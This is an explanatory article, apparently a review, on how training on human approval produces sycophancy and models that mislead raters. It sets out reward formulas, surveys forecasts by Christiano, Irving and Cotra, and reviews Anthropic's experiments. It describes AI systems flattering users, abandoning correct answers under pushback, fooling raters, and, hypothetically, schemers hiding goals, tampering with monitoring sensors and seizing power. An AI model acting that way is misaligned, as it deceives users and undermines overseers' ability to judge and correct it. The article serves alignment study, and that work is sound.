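# Sycophancy and Misleading of Raters as Predicted Failures of Training on Human Approval

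## How training on human approval works and what sycophancy means

In research on language models, sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor what a user believes or wants to hear over what is accurate or sound. A model is sycophantic if it confirms a user's false belief, or if it praises a weak business plan because the user seems proud of it. For example, OpenAI withdrew an update to its chat model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the updated model flattered people too much.

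Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, expected this kind of failure before chat models were common. Developers train these models partly on human judgments of their answers, and people can only reward what looks good to them. "Approval training" here means any training in which human judgments of a model's outputs supply the reward, whether people give the judgments directly or another model predicts them. Researchers disagree about whether its failures are ordinary engineering faults or signs of a limit inherent in rewarding approval, and the answer depends on details of how the training works.

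### From raw text to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of prompting Llama 3.1 405B, before any further training, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

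In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example conversations and train the model to imitate the answers in them. The preference stage follows, using comparisons between answers instead of examples. Many recent models go through one more stage, in which a program checks each answer.

The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually complete record of such a pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 56 days of training and evaluation for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Pretraining and its follow-on stages took roughly 47 days, and SFT, the preference stage and the automatically checked stage took the other nine. Commercial developers publish much less. According to Lambert, their models go through many rounds of training, and some recent pipelines train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into one.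 The four-stage order is therefore a simplification, but it is good enough for asking which kind of training produces which behavior.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

The preference stage relies on the fact that judging which of two answers is better is much easier than writing a good one. Developers pay people, called raters, to read a prompt with two model answers and mark the better one. They then fit a reward model to many thousands of these choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that makes it output a single number for any answer.

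The standard link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log P(chosen beats rejected) over all the pairs. This calculation has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the scores only to the extent that raters' choices track it.

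Suppose a parent believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and asks for a paragraph about it for a child's school project. One answer is a vivid paragraph built on the claim. The other explains that nobody can see the wall from the Moon and offers a plainer paragraph without the claim. The correction is the better answer, but a rater who shares the parent's belief and has forty more comparisons to get through may well pick the vivid paragraph. A rater who knows better might also pick it, because it does what the parent asked. In both cases the dataset shows only that the vivid paragraph won, and training pushes its score up relative to the correction. Sometimes every answer in a comparison is wrong, and Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is often just the better of those on offer, not the correct one.

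### Training against the reward

The language model under training is called the policy, because one can see it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective in this form:

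maximize: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the policy, and π_ref the model at the start of the stage, normally just after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from that starting model. It is zero when the two distributions match and large when the policy gives high probability to answers that the starting model would almost never produce. The number β sets the size of the penalty for drifting.

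The penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. A policy that moves too far from those answers can produce text that scores well but that people don't like. Lambert calls this over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the actual quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

The objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

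π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Take two answers that start out equally likely, one of which scores a single point higher. With β = 1 it ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other, and with β = 0.5 it ends up 7.4 times as likely. A stiffer penalty shrinks the shift but never reverses it, and the penalty is blind to why an answer scored well. (Notation varies. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so a large β in their paper means more pressure toward reward.)

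Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without changing the policy. It draws N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If the kind of answer that the reward model scores highest turns up one time in ten, then 16 draws will include at least one such answer about 81% of the time, and best-of-N will select it. Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N and the penalized objective have much the same effect, since both reweight the starting model's answers toward the high-scoring ones, with N or the penalty weight setting the strength. Best-of-N is therefore useful in experiments for separating the reward model's effect from the quirks of any training run.

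Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues take the exact solution above and solve it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which takes far too much computation. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between their scores. The chance that A beats B can then be written entirely in terms of probabilities from the two language models, so developers can train the policy directly on the comparisons. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO removes the separate reward model, but the data still reflects the raters' tastes, and the policy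 now learns any lean toward agreeable answers directly from that data.

The judge can also be an AI model. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's preference stage used 125,000 pairs from a heuristic, another 125,000 from the verdicts of a GPT model, and 10,000 from synthetic multi-turn conversations. Human approval affects a pipeline like that indirectly, through whatever shaped the judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but systematically biased.

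The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares the model's answer with a known result, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, the answer 77 gets a reward of 1 however the model phrases it, so flattery doesn't help. But most of what people ask a chat model has no known correct answer to check against, such as whether a cover letter is any good or whether a sister was right to be angry. For those questions, developers still depend on human approval or on something that imitates it.

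### What counts as sycophancy

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the traditional sense of sycophancy, calculated insincerity for personal gain, assumes a human with motives. Researchers who work on language models mostly use the word for the behavior, without assuming a motive. In an influential early definition, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) described it as responses that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Shapira and colleagues quantify a similar idea by measuring how strongly, on average, a model's answers endorse a false belief that the user signals in the prompt. Their definition excludes mistakes the model would make whatever the user believed.

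Sycophancy covers several behaviors. Deference is moving an answer toward a claim or opinion that the user has stated. Capitulation is abandoning an answer already given because the user objects without offering new evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tests the two separately, giving a wrong opinion from the user on some questions and pushback with no content on others. Its sycophancy rate counts only questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that would have answered wrongly anyway has not given up a correct answer.

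Social sycophancy is protecting the user's self-image, for example by approving of their conduct in a quarrel or accepting their account of who started it. Its most obvious form is flattery, or unearned praise of the person or their work. An answer can be socially sycophantic without containing a false statement, so there is often no correct answer to compare it with.

Users are often right, and a model should change its answer in response to a good argument, so agreement is not in itself a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the answers people prefer are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest margins often occur where agreement is appropriate. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at a boundary, where accommodating the user starts to compromise the answer's epistemic integrity. This description seems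 right, but it doesn't specify where the boundary lies.

Researchers disagree on where it lies. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors in them by what the model was responding to and how openly it did so. The table shows how many papers covered each combination (a paper can count more than once).

| | User's factual claims | User's opinions | User's traits and abilities | User's emotions |
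|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit (open agreement or praise) | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit (framing, omission, tone) | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The evidence is most plentiful for questions with known correct answers. Benchmarks built on different cells can rank the same models in opposite orders.

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), and 94% of them agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The highest-rated behavior was switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after pushback. Siding with a user's position scored about the same whether the model did it openly (1.13) or through framing and omission (1.20). Openness made a large difference for behavior directed at the user as a person, where explicit forms averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14, barely above neutral. This suggests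 that many experts do not regard a model as sycophantic when it quietly leaves out hurtful feedback.

The ratings had a reliability of 0.96 when averaged over the whole panel, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.18 for a single expert. Some of that gap may come from experts using the seven-point scale differently rather than having different concepts of sycophancy. The sample was also mostly academic and mostly American. Even so, a researcher who labels answers alone, by personal judgment, would probably measure sycophancy differently than a colleague would. The experts also largely agreed (89%) that preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy, but a survey of opinion cannot replace an experiment.

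### Agreement, persuasion and intent

Agreeing with a user and convincing a rater of something false can occur separately, though discussions of approval training often conflate them. A flawed proof or a broken program can win a rater's approval even when the prompt expresses no opinion to agree with. A model that repeats a user's mistake may persuade nobody, since the user already believed it.

The claim that a model intends to deceive is much stronger than the claim that it gives agreeable answers or misleads raters. It means, roughly, that the model represents the truth and selects a falsehood in order to mislead. Neither an agreeable answer nor a fooled rater establishes that. The training described above can produce both without any intent, because it makes answers that win comparisons more probable, whatever made them win. Ye and colleagues leave intent out of their definition because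 most experiments cannot observe it directly. Models may still deceive on purpose, but a sycophancy score is poor evidence that they do.

It also matters whose approval supplies the reward. Raters follow written instructions and usually judge answers to questions in which they have no stake. Users give feedback, such as a thumbs-up click, on answers about their own beliefs, plans and writing. Flattery is aimed at the user, so a rater who reads the exchange afterwards has less reason to be pleased by it. But a rater can also be in the user's position. In an early interface that Anthropic built for collecting comparisons, the rater talked with the model and then chose between its replies. Inspired by the researcher John Schulman, Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Some developers train on user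 feedback, while others use it only to compare models.

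## What theorists predicted before the evidence came in

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed that people could train software by choosing between pairs of short video clips. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices with the Bradley-Terry formula and trained a policy against it. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which people made in less than an hour. That same year, a model learned to fool its raters in a robot simulation.

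OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the same research, also describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters had trouble judging depth on flat video. If a fake grasp looks the same as a real one, raters will choose it just as often, so the reward doesn't favor the real one. The researchers addressed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

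The robot didn't flatter anyone, and its behavior didn't require any intent to deceive. The case is important because the raters' mistake was systematic. Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless raters by assuming a 10% chance that any choice was random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but a bad camera angle misleads every rater in the same direction, so more comparisons from that angle only reinforce the mistake.

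Collecting new comparisons throughout training does prevent some failures. When the researchers collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. A rater who watches new clips of that agent can see what is wrong and mark it down, which a rater watching the hand could not do.

### Judges who cannot check the answer

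According to the blog post, the method is only as good as the evaluators' sense of what looks correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed this into a more general forecast in *AI safety via debate*. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't demonstrate others, such as a backflip in an unfamiliar robot body, but they can tell a good attempt from a bad one. On still harder tasks they can't judge the result, because the behavior is too hard to understand or the answer has a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Training on direct human judgment can fail on those tasks, and Irving and colleagues expected subtle alignment problems to get worse as systems became more capable.

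As a remedy, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. They listed belief bias as a possible weakness. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether it fits what they already believe rather than whether it is valid. A debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts may be hard to beat, and the researchers thought the best debaters would probably learn to influence this bias. They also admitted that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive, but added that the problem isn't unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning agents can already learn to fool their reward functions.

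The same paper includes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the experimenters picked the pixels at random, the judge's errors were spread fairly widely over the digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels instead, the judge became more accurate overall, but the lies that still succeeded were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. For example, a liar could pass off a 4 as a 9 particularly easily. Irving and colleagues attributed this to a rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels, which kept the honest player from showing that part of a supposed 8 was missing. The experiment is weak evidence about human judges, but it illustrates how a search for convincing moves finds a particular judge's weaknesses.

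Irving and colleagues gave no dates or error rates, and said that only experiments could show whether people are good enough judges. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) made a broader and even vaguer prediction, that machine learning would widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading people, and goals that are hard to measure, such as helping them find the truth. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many persuasion strategies and keep whichever ones work. But you can't use trial and error to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded.

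Christiano expected people to manage for a while by noticing problems and improving their measurements, until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to keep up. The essay also considers systems that seek influence for its own sake. Christiano warned that giving more influence to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy for getting influence, and that a careless test of niceness can make matters worse. The account covers a whole society, without dates or magnitudes, and Christiano wrote that none of its concerns were new.

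### Saints, sycophants and schemers

The word "sycophant" is central to Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without résumés or references. The candidates include saints, who sincerely want to help; sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions; and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child could ask each candidate to explain a strategy, but a sycophant's terrible strategy may sound excellent to an eight-year-old. A trial period has a similar weakness, because the child still has to judge the results.

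The child stands for people who train a model more capable than themselves, and Cotra's sycophant is a model that seeks only their approval, by any means. A sycophantic financial adviser puts customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look wonderful. A biotechnology model secretly releases pathogens so that it can quickly produce the cure. Such models might even tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to monitor events.

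A sycophant in Cotra's sense seeks raters' approval by whatever means work, which need not include flattery. It would be blunt with users if raters rewarded bluntness. A chat model that praises bad poems may only have picked up a habit of praising poems. Evidence that chat models flatter people is therefore not evidence that they are sycophants in Cotra's sense.

Unlike sycophants, schemers seek approval only as a means to some other goal. Cotra's example is a drug-design model that develops a drive to understand physics. It behaves helpfully during training so that training won't remove this drive, and it stops seeking approval once people can no longer control it. In a comment under the essay, Cotra linked sycophants specifically to naive reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is flawed.

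The 2021 essay gives no probabilities, though Cotra leaned toward pessimism. Cotra reported that optimists think rewarding honest answers where people can check them is reasonably likely to produce a model that also answers honestly where people are confused or mistaken. Cotra was unsure whether penalizing bad behavior when people catch it would correct a sycophantic model's motives or only teach it to hide that behavior.

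Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes an imaginary company that trains a model called Alex with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. Alex comes to understand how its training works, including the psychology of its evaluators. Whenever the evaluators are wrong and Alex knows better, Alex gets less reward for the honest answer than for the one they believe. Cotra gives the example of a model that the Catholic Church trains in the 1400s. The model discovers that the Earth goes around the Sun, but it gets more reward for keeping quiet about it.

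Cotra uses "playing the training game" to mean behaving as well as possible in the evaluators' eyes while knowingly going against their intentions whenever that earns more reward. Complete honesty can at best earn as much reward as this strategy, and only if the training data contain no case where Alex, her hypothetical model, could tell that dishonesty would earn more. More thoughtful evaluators would remove some of these cases, but Alex would then have an incentive to exploit whatever weaknesses those evaluators had.

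Cotra worried that whatever strategy led a model to tell white lies, or to slant answers to suit an evaluator's politics, might carry over to situations with much higher stakes. Cotra did not consider these behaviors an existential threat in themselves, since students and employees do the same all the time. Cotra also expected ordinary safety work to remove most of the visible everyday problems, such as prejudiced speech, but thought that penalizing a model for a failed attempt to seize power would probably teach it to be more patient.

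Cotra's forecast was the most specific of the early ones. Cotra judged an AI takeover more likely than not if three assumptions held: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, training on human approval scales far enough, and developers take only basic precautions. Cotra didn't claim that the first and third would hold. In a March 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra was less worried about extinction than at an earlier peak, partly because public opinion had turned out more cautious than expected and partly because there seemed to be more useful alignment research to do.

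Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, restated much of this in machine learning terms. If supervisors regularly give rewards based on false beliefs, a policy may learn the goal of being as convincing as possible, since that earns more reward than telling the truth. They expected crude exploitation of raters to come first and be easy to spot, and supervisors to struggle later to tell whether a policy had improved or had only learned which misbehavior goes unnoticed. Ngo and colleagues urged caution because many of their concepts were still informal.

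A first version of the paper circulated in 2022. The published version is only partly a forecast, because it could already cite Perez and colleagues' early test of whether models match their answers to a user's views.

### Five claims that experiments can test

The subjects of these texts range from a robot simulation to the fate of civilization, but most of their predictions about approval training amount to five claims.

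| Claim | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models will agree with their evaluators | Approval training increases agreement with stated views, including false ones | The same model agrees just as much before that training, or less after it |
| They will mislead evaluators who cannot check | After training, raters accept a larger share of the wrong answers | Approval rises only because more answers are right |
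| The problem will grow with capability and task difficulty | Under the same training, larger models or harder tasks produce more fooled raters | The effect stays flat or shrinks |
| Corrections will favor versions that are harder to detect | Bad behavior falls on the tests used in training but persists elsewhere | It falls about as much on tests that played no part in training |
| The tendency will generalize to dangerous conduct | Models rewarded for pleasing people go on to tamper or sabotage more than comparison models do | Repeated experiments with capable models find no such spread |

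Testing the first claim requires comparing the same model before and after approval training, because a model with a high agreement score might have learned to agree from ordinary human conversation before any rater saw its answers. Agreement with users is also only indirect evidence, since the forecasts are about evaluators.

To test whether models mislead raters, researchers need to know the right answers even though the raters don't. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and raters accept 20 of the 50 wrong answers. That is a false positive rate of 40%. If the model still gets 50 wrong after training but raters now accept 30 of them, the rate has risen to 60%, and the model has become more convincing without becoming more accurate. If it instead gets 40 wrong after training and raters accept 16, the rate is still 40%. Raters approve of more answers in that case too, but only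 because more of them are right.

More capable models could mislead raters less or more. They make fewer mistakes on a given task, so they have fewer errors to defend, but people also give them harder tasks. Ngo and colleagues give one reason to expect the problem to grow with model size. When the examples in a prompt carry false labels, small language models commonly ignore them, whereas larger ones pick up on the consistent mislabeling and produce more falsehoods. If larger models are also better at noticing what a rater consistently gets wrong, training on approval should likewise lead them to produce more falsehoods. Comparing successive commercial models is a poor test of this, because developers change the training along with the size.

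The claim about corrections is the hardest to test fairly, partly because it has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, training removes the misbehavior that raters catch, so more of what remains is hard to catch. Suppose a model flatters users openly 50 times and slants its answers subtly another 50 times. Raters catch nine in ten of the open cases and one in ten of the subtle ones, and training removes exactly what they catch. That leaves 5 open cases and 45 subtle ones. There is less of both kinds, but the subtle share has risen from 50% to 90%. This result is close to arithmetic and doesn't require the model to be cunning. In the strong form, penalties produce *new* misbehavior that raters are less likely to catch. Cotra, and Ngo and colleagues, were worried about the strong form.

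Cotra acknowledged that the evidence could stay ambiguous for years. If researchers train out one unintended behavior after another and eventually stop finding any, optimists will conclude that the methods work, while pessimists will answer that a model that had learned to anticipate the tests would look the same. Tests that developers keep out of training would help, especially if both sides agreed beforehand on what the results would mean, but a sufficiently capable model might recognize those too.

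Generalization is plausible in principle, since models extend what they learn beyond their training examples. Ngo and colleagues give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English but which also followed them in French. Generalizing from pleasing people to sabotage would be a much larger step. An experiment could train one copy of a model to please people and another to be accurate, then give both a chance to falsify their own test results. A difference between them would support the claim, but no experiment can settle its most extreme version because, as Cotra points out, nobody can safely test a model in a situation where civilization really is vulnerable to it.

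### Whether the first prediction was too easy

One objection is that anyone could have predicted the agreement, since people flatter those who pay them and a model rewarded according to human judgments could be expected to do the same. Cotra herself compares such a model to baristas who act more charming to earn better tips.

I think this objection is mostly right, and some rough numbers show why.

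Suppose someone thinks these failures are equally likely to be an ordinary engineering fault or a limit built into approval training. If agreement had a 90% chance of appearing under an engineering fault and a 95% chance under a built-in limit, observing it would raise the probability of a built-in limit from 50% to only about 51%. A result three times as likely under a built-in limit would raise it to 75%. The early texts also did not specify how much models would agree, which makes the prediction even easier to satisfy.

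The prediction could have failed, though. Developers can tell raters to prefer accuracy, and raters might have followed that instruction well enough that training made models less agreeable. Theorists also proposed a mechanism, that reward depends on what evaluators believe, which researchers can test separately by looking at which answers raters choose. Theorists would deserve more credit for getting the mechanism right than for predicting the flattery.

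The claim about misleading raters was not purely a prediction either, since the robot hand example came before the essays. But it was a riskier prediction when applied to language, because the optimists Cotra described expected a model that learns honesty on questions people can check to stay honest on questions they can't. Cotra expected such a model to exploit evaluators' mistakes wherever it could get away with it. An experiment that compares the two kinds of question can therefore count against either side.

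## How raters' preference for agreement becomes the model's behavior

The theorists' mechanism requires that raters favor answers that agree with the user, and that training turn this preference into behavior. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined both conditions in 2023, after checking that sycophancy was common in five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

The models tested praised an argument more when users said beforehand that they liked it, and criticized it more when users said they disliked it. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. If the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The models also repeated users' mistakes. For example, when a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, they analyzed it as hers, although they could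 name the right poet when asked.

All five models had been trained on human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that raters' preferences caused the sycophancy, so the researchers examined which responses raters had chosen.

### What raters chose

They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers used these labels to predict the raters' choices:

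P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they tie. Each α is the feature's weight, and σ is the same Bradley-Terry curve that reward models use. Because the formula includes all the features at once, it can estimate the effect of agreeing with the user separately from that of, say, being well written.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor. Truthfulness also helped, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. An answer that differed from the other only in agreeing with the user would therefore win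 at most about 56% of the time.

Even that may overstate the problem, because when the user is right, the agreeing answer is also the true one. If GPT-4 sometimes failed to identify the more accurate answer, the formula's estimate of the effect of agreement would include some of the effect of accuracy.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* examines whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The paper used an AI grader to score the answers in three datasets, then took how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. It repeated the calculation for inappropriate agreement only, where the answer went along with a claim that needed correction or qualification.

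| Dataset | Who judged | Gap for all agreement (points) | Gap for inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site for comparing models | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +0.1 |

Most of the raters' preference for agreeable answers disappears when agreement with users who were right is excluded. In all three datasets, the answers raters preferred were also less likely than the ones they rejected to challenge a user who was right.

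The averages are small, but some of the differences behind them are large. When users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, the gap for all agreement was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which looked at 1,404 requests for personal advice in three other datasets, found that preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. Raters do lean toward agreement, but usually only slightly, and the lean depends heavily on who is judging and what the user has said.

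### Polished falsehoods against corrections

Ordinary comparisons rarely include both a persuasive falsehood and a good correction, so Sharma and colleagues built pairs that do. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each prompt, the user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

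To make the false answers as convincing as possible, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception, and kept the one that an Anthropic reward model scored highest. Claude 2's reward model then scored these answers above bare corrections, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. A bare correction is a poor answer even when it is right, which makes this result less alarming. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer scored higher 45% of the time.

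If people had reliably chosen the explained corrections, Anthropic could have improved the reward model just by collecting more comparisons. The researchers asked five crowdworkers to judge each pair, without letting them look anything up. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user in the prompt, so the false answers weren't flattering them. They must have found the argument convincing or already believed the claim. (A few of the claims may even be true, as the researchers acknowledge.)

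The weakness mattered when the researchers again drew 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive and this time used Claude 2's reward model to choose among them. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its choices were sycophantic. An ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have cut that to about 25%. A truthful answer was therefore available for roughly three-quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model passed over it about two times in three.

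With an ordinary model instead of a deceptive one, the results were mixed. Best-of-N selection with up to 32 answers made the model less likely to defer to wrong suggestions or repeat misattributions, but biased feedback and repeated misattributions both increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy was already present when that stage began, so earlier stages had probably contributed to it. Inserting a request for truthful answers before each conversation produced a variant of the reward model, and selecting with this variant consistently gave less sycophantic answers. The original reward model was therefore failing to select some of the more truthful answers available, even where it reduced sycophancy overall.

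### How a reward gap moves the policy

The same reward model can push sycophancy up in one case and down in another, and Shapira and colleagues worked out what decides the direction. Take a prompt in which the user signals a false belief. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let *s* be the strength of optimization, which is the inverse of the penalty weight β in the objective given earlier. At the exact solution of that objective, the probability of agreement has changed by:

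change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(s·r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers, and Z is the average of e^(s·r) over those answers. Z is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers get more exponential weight on average than correcting ones. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take a more intuitive form:

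change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here *p* is the starting model's probability of agreeing, m₁ is the average of e^(s·r) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correcting one. Setting the correcting score to 0 gives m₀ = 1. At strength 1, m₁ = e ≈ 2.72 and Z = 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 ≈ 1.52. Agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. The table also covers other strengths and a model that starts out agreeing only 1% of the time.

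| Optimization strength | Model starting at 30% | Model starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 76% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

The second model is better protected because it produces few agreeing answers for the reward to favor. In the formula, p(1 − p) is 0.21 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification nearly vanishes when a model is confident in what it knows, regardless of what the user believes. That holds under moderate pressure, but the last row of the table shows that enough pressure can overcome even a very low starting rate.

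*p* measures what the model says to a user who holds the false belief, so it can be high even when the model knows the right answer. Sharma and colleagues found that models often abandoned correct answers when challenged, even after claiming at least 95% confidence in them.

For weak optimization, the formula reduces to a simple approximation:

change in agreement ≈ s · p(1 − p) · reward gap

The reward gap is the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. If the gap is negative, training makes corrections more common. In the example above, giving the extra point to corrections instead would lower agreement from 30% to about 14% at strength 1.

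Under strong optimization, average scores can be a poor guide to the model's behavior, because exponential weighting favors rare answers with very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 10. Corrections average only 0.1, so the reward gap favors agreement, and agreement rises at strength 0.2. By strength 0.5, the few high-scoring corrections carry enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. A few agreeing answers with unusually high scores could likewise increase agreement more than the averages suggest.

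Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule:

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. With N = 16, an answer's weight is U^15, which is about 0.00003 for an answer at the median (U = 0.5) and about 0.86 for one at the 99th percentile. So as N grows, the outcome depends increasingly on whether the highest-scoring answers agree with the user or correct them.

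### Which comparisons create the gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. Comparing two agreeing answers can teach the reward model which is better written, but not how agreement compares with correction.

If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and there is enough data, the reward gap equals the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, log[P/(1 − P)], averaged over all mixed pairs. If raters choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every mixed pair, the gap is one point, as in the worked example. Strong optimization can turn even a slight preference into a large change in behavior. If raters chose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, roughly the largest effect of any one feature in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the gap would be 0.24, and agreement would rise from 30%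 to about 35% at strength 1 and to about 53% at strength 4.

That calculation is only an illustration, because the 56% figure assumes that the two answers are equally truthful. When the user is wrong, the correction is more truthful, and raters reward truthfulness too. The gap is the preference for agreement minus the preference for truthfulness, so it can easily be negative.

A majority for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive gap either. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative because one near-certain loss outweighs many narrow wins. Raters' real choices may also not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. In that case, the theory guarantees a positive gap only if the preference for agreement is large enough to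 outweigh the reward model's errors.

The relevant bias favors whatever the user believes rather than one side of an issue. Raters could prefer the agreeing answer both when one user says a policy works and when another says it fails. A dataset with equal numbers of each kind of user would look balanced but still teach the reward model to favor agreement.

A model can also become sycophantic without biased raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that preference training can pass on a tendency to agree from the models that supply the answers, even when the data has nothing to do with agreeing.

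### Reward gaps in actual reward models

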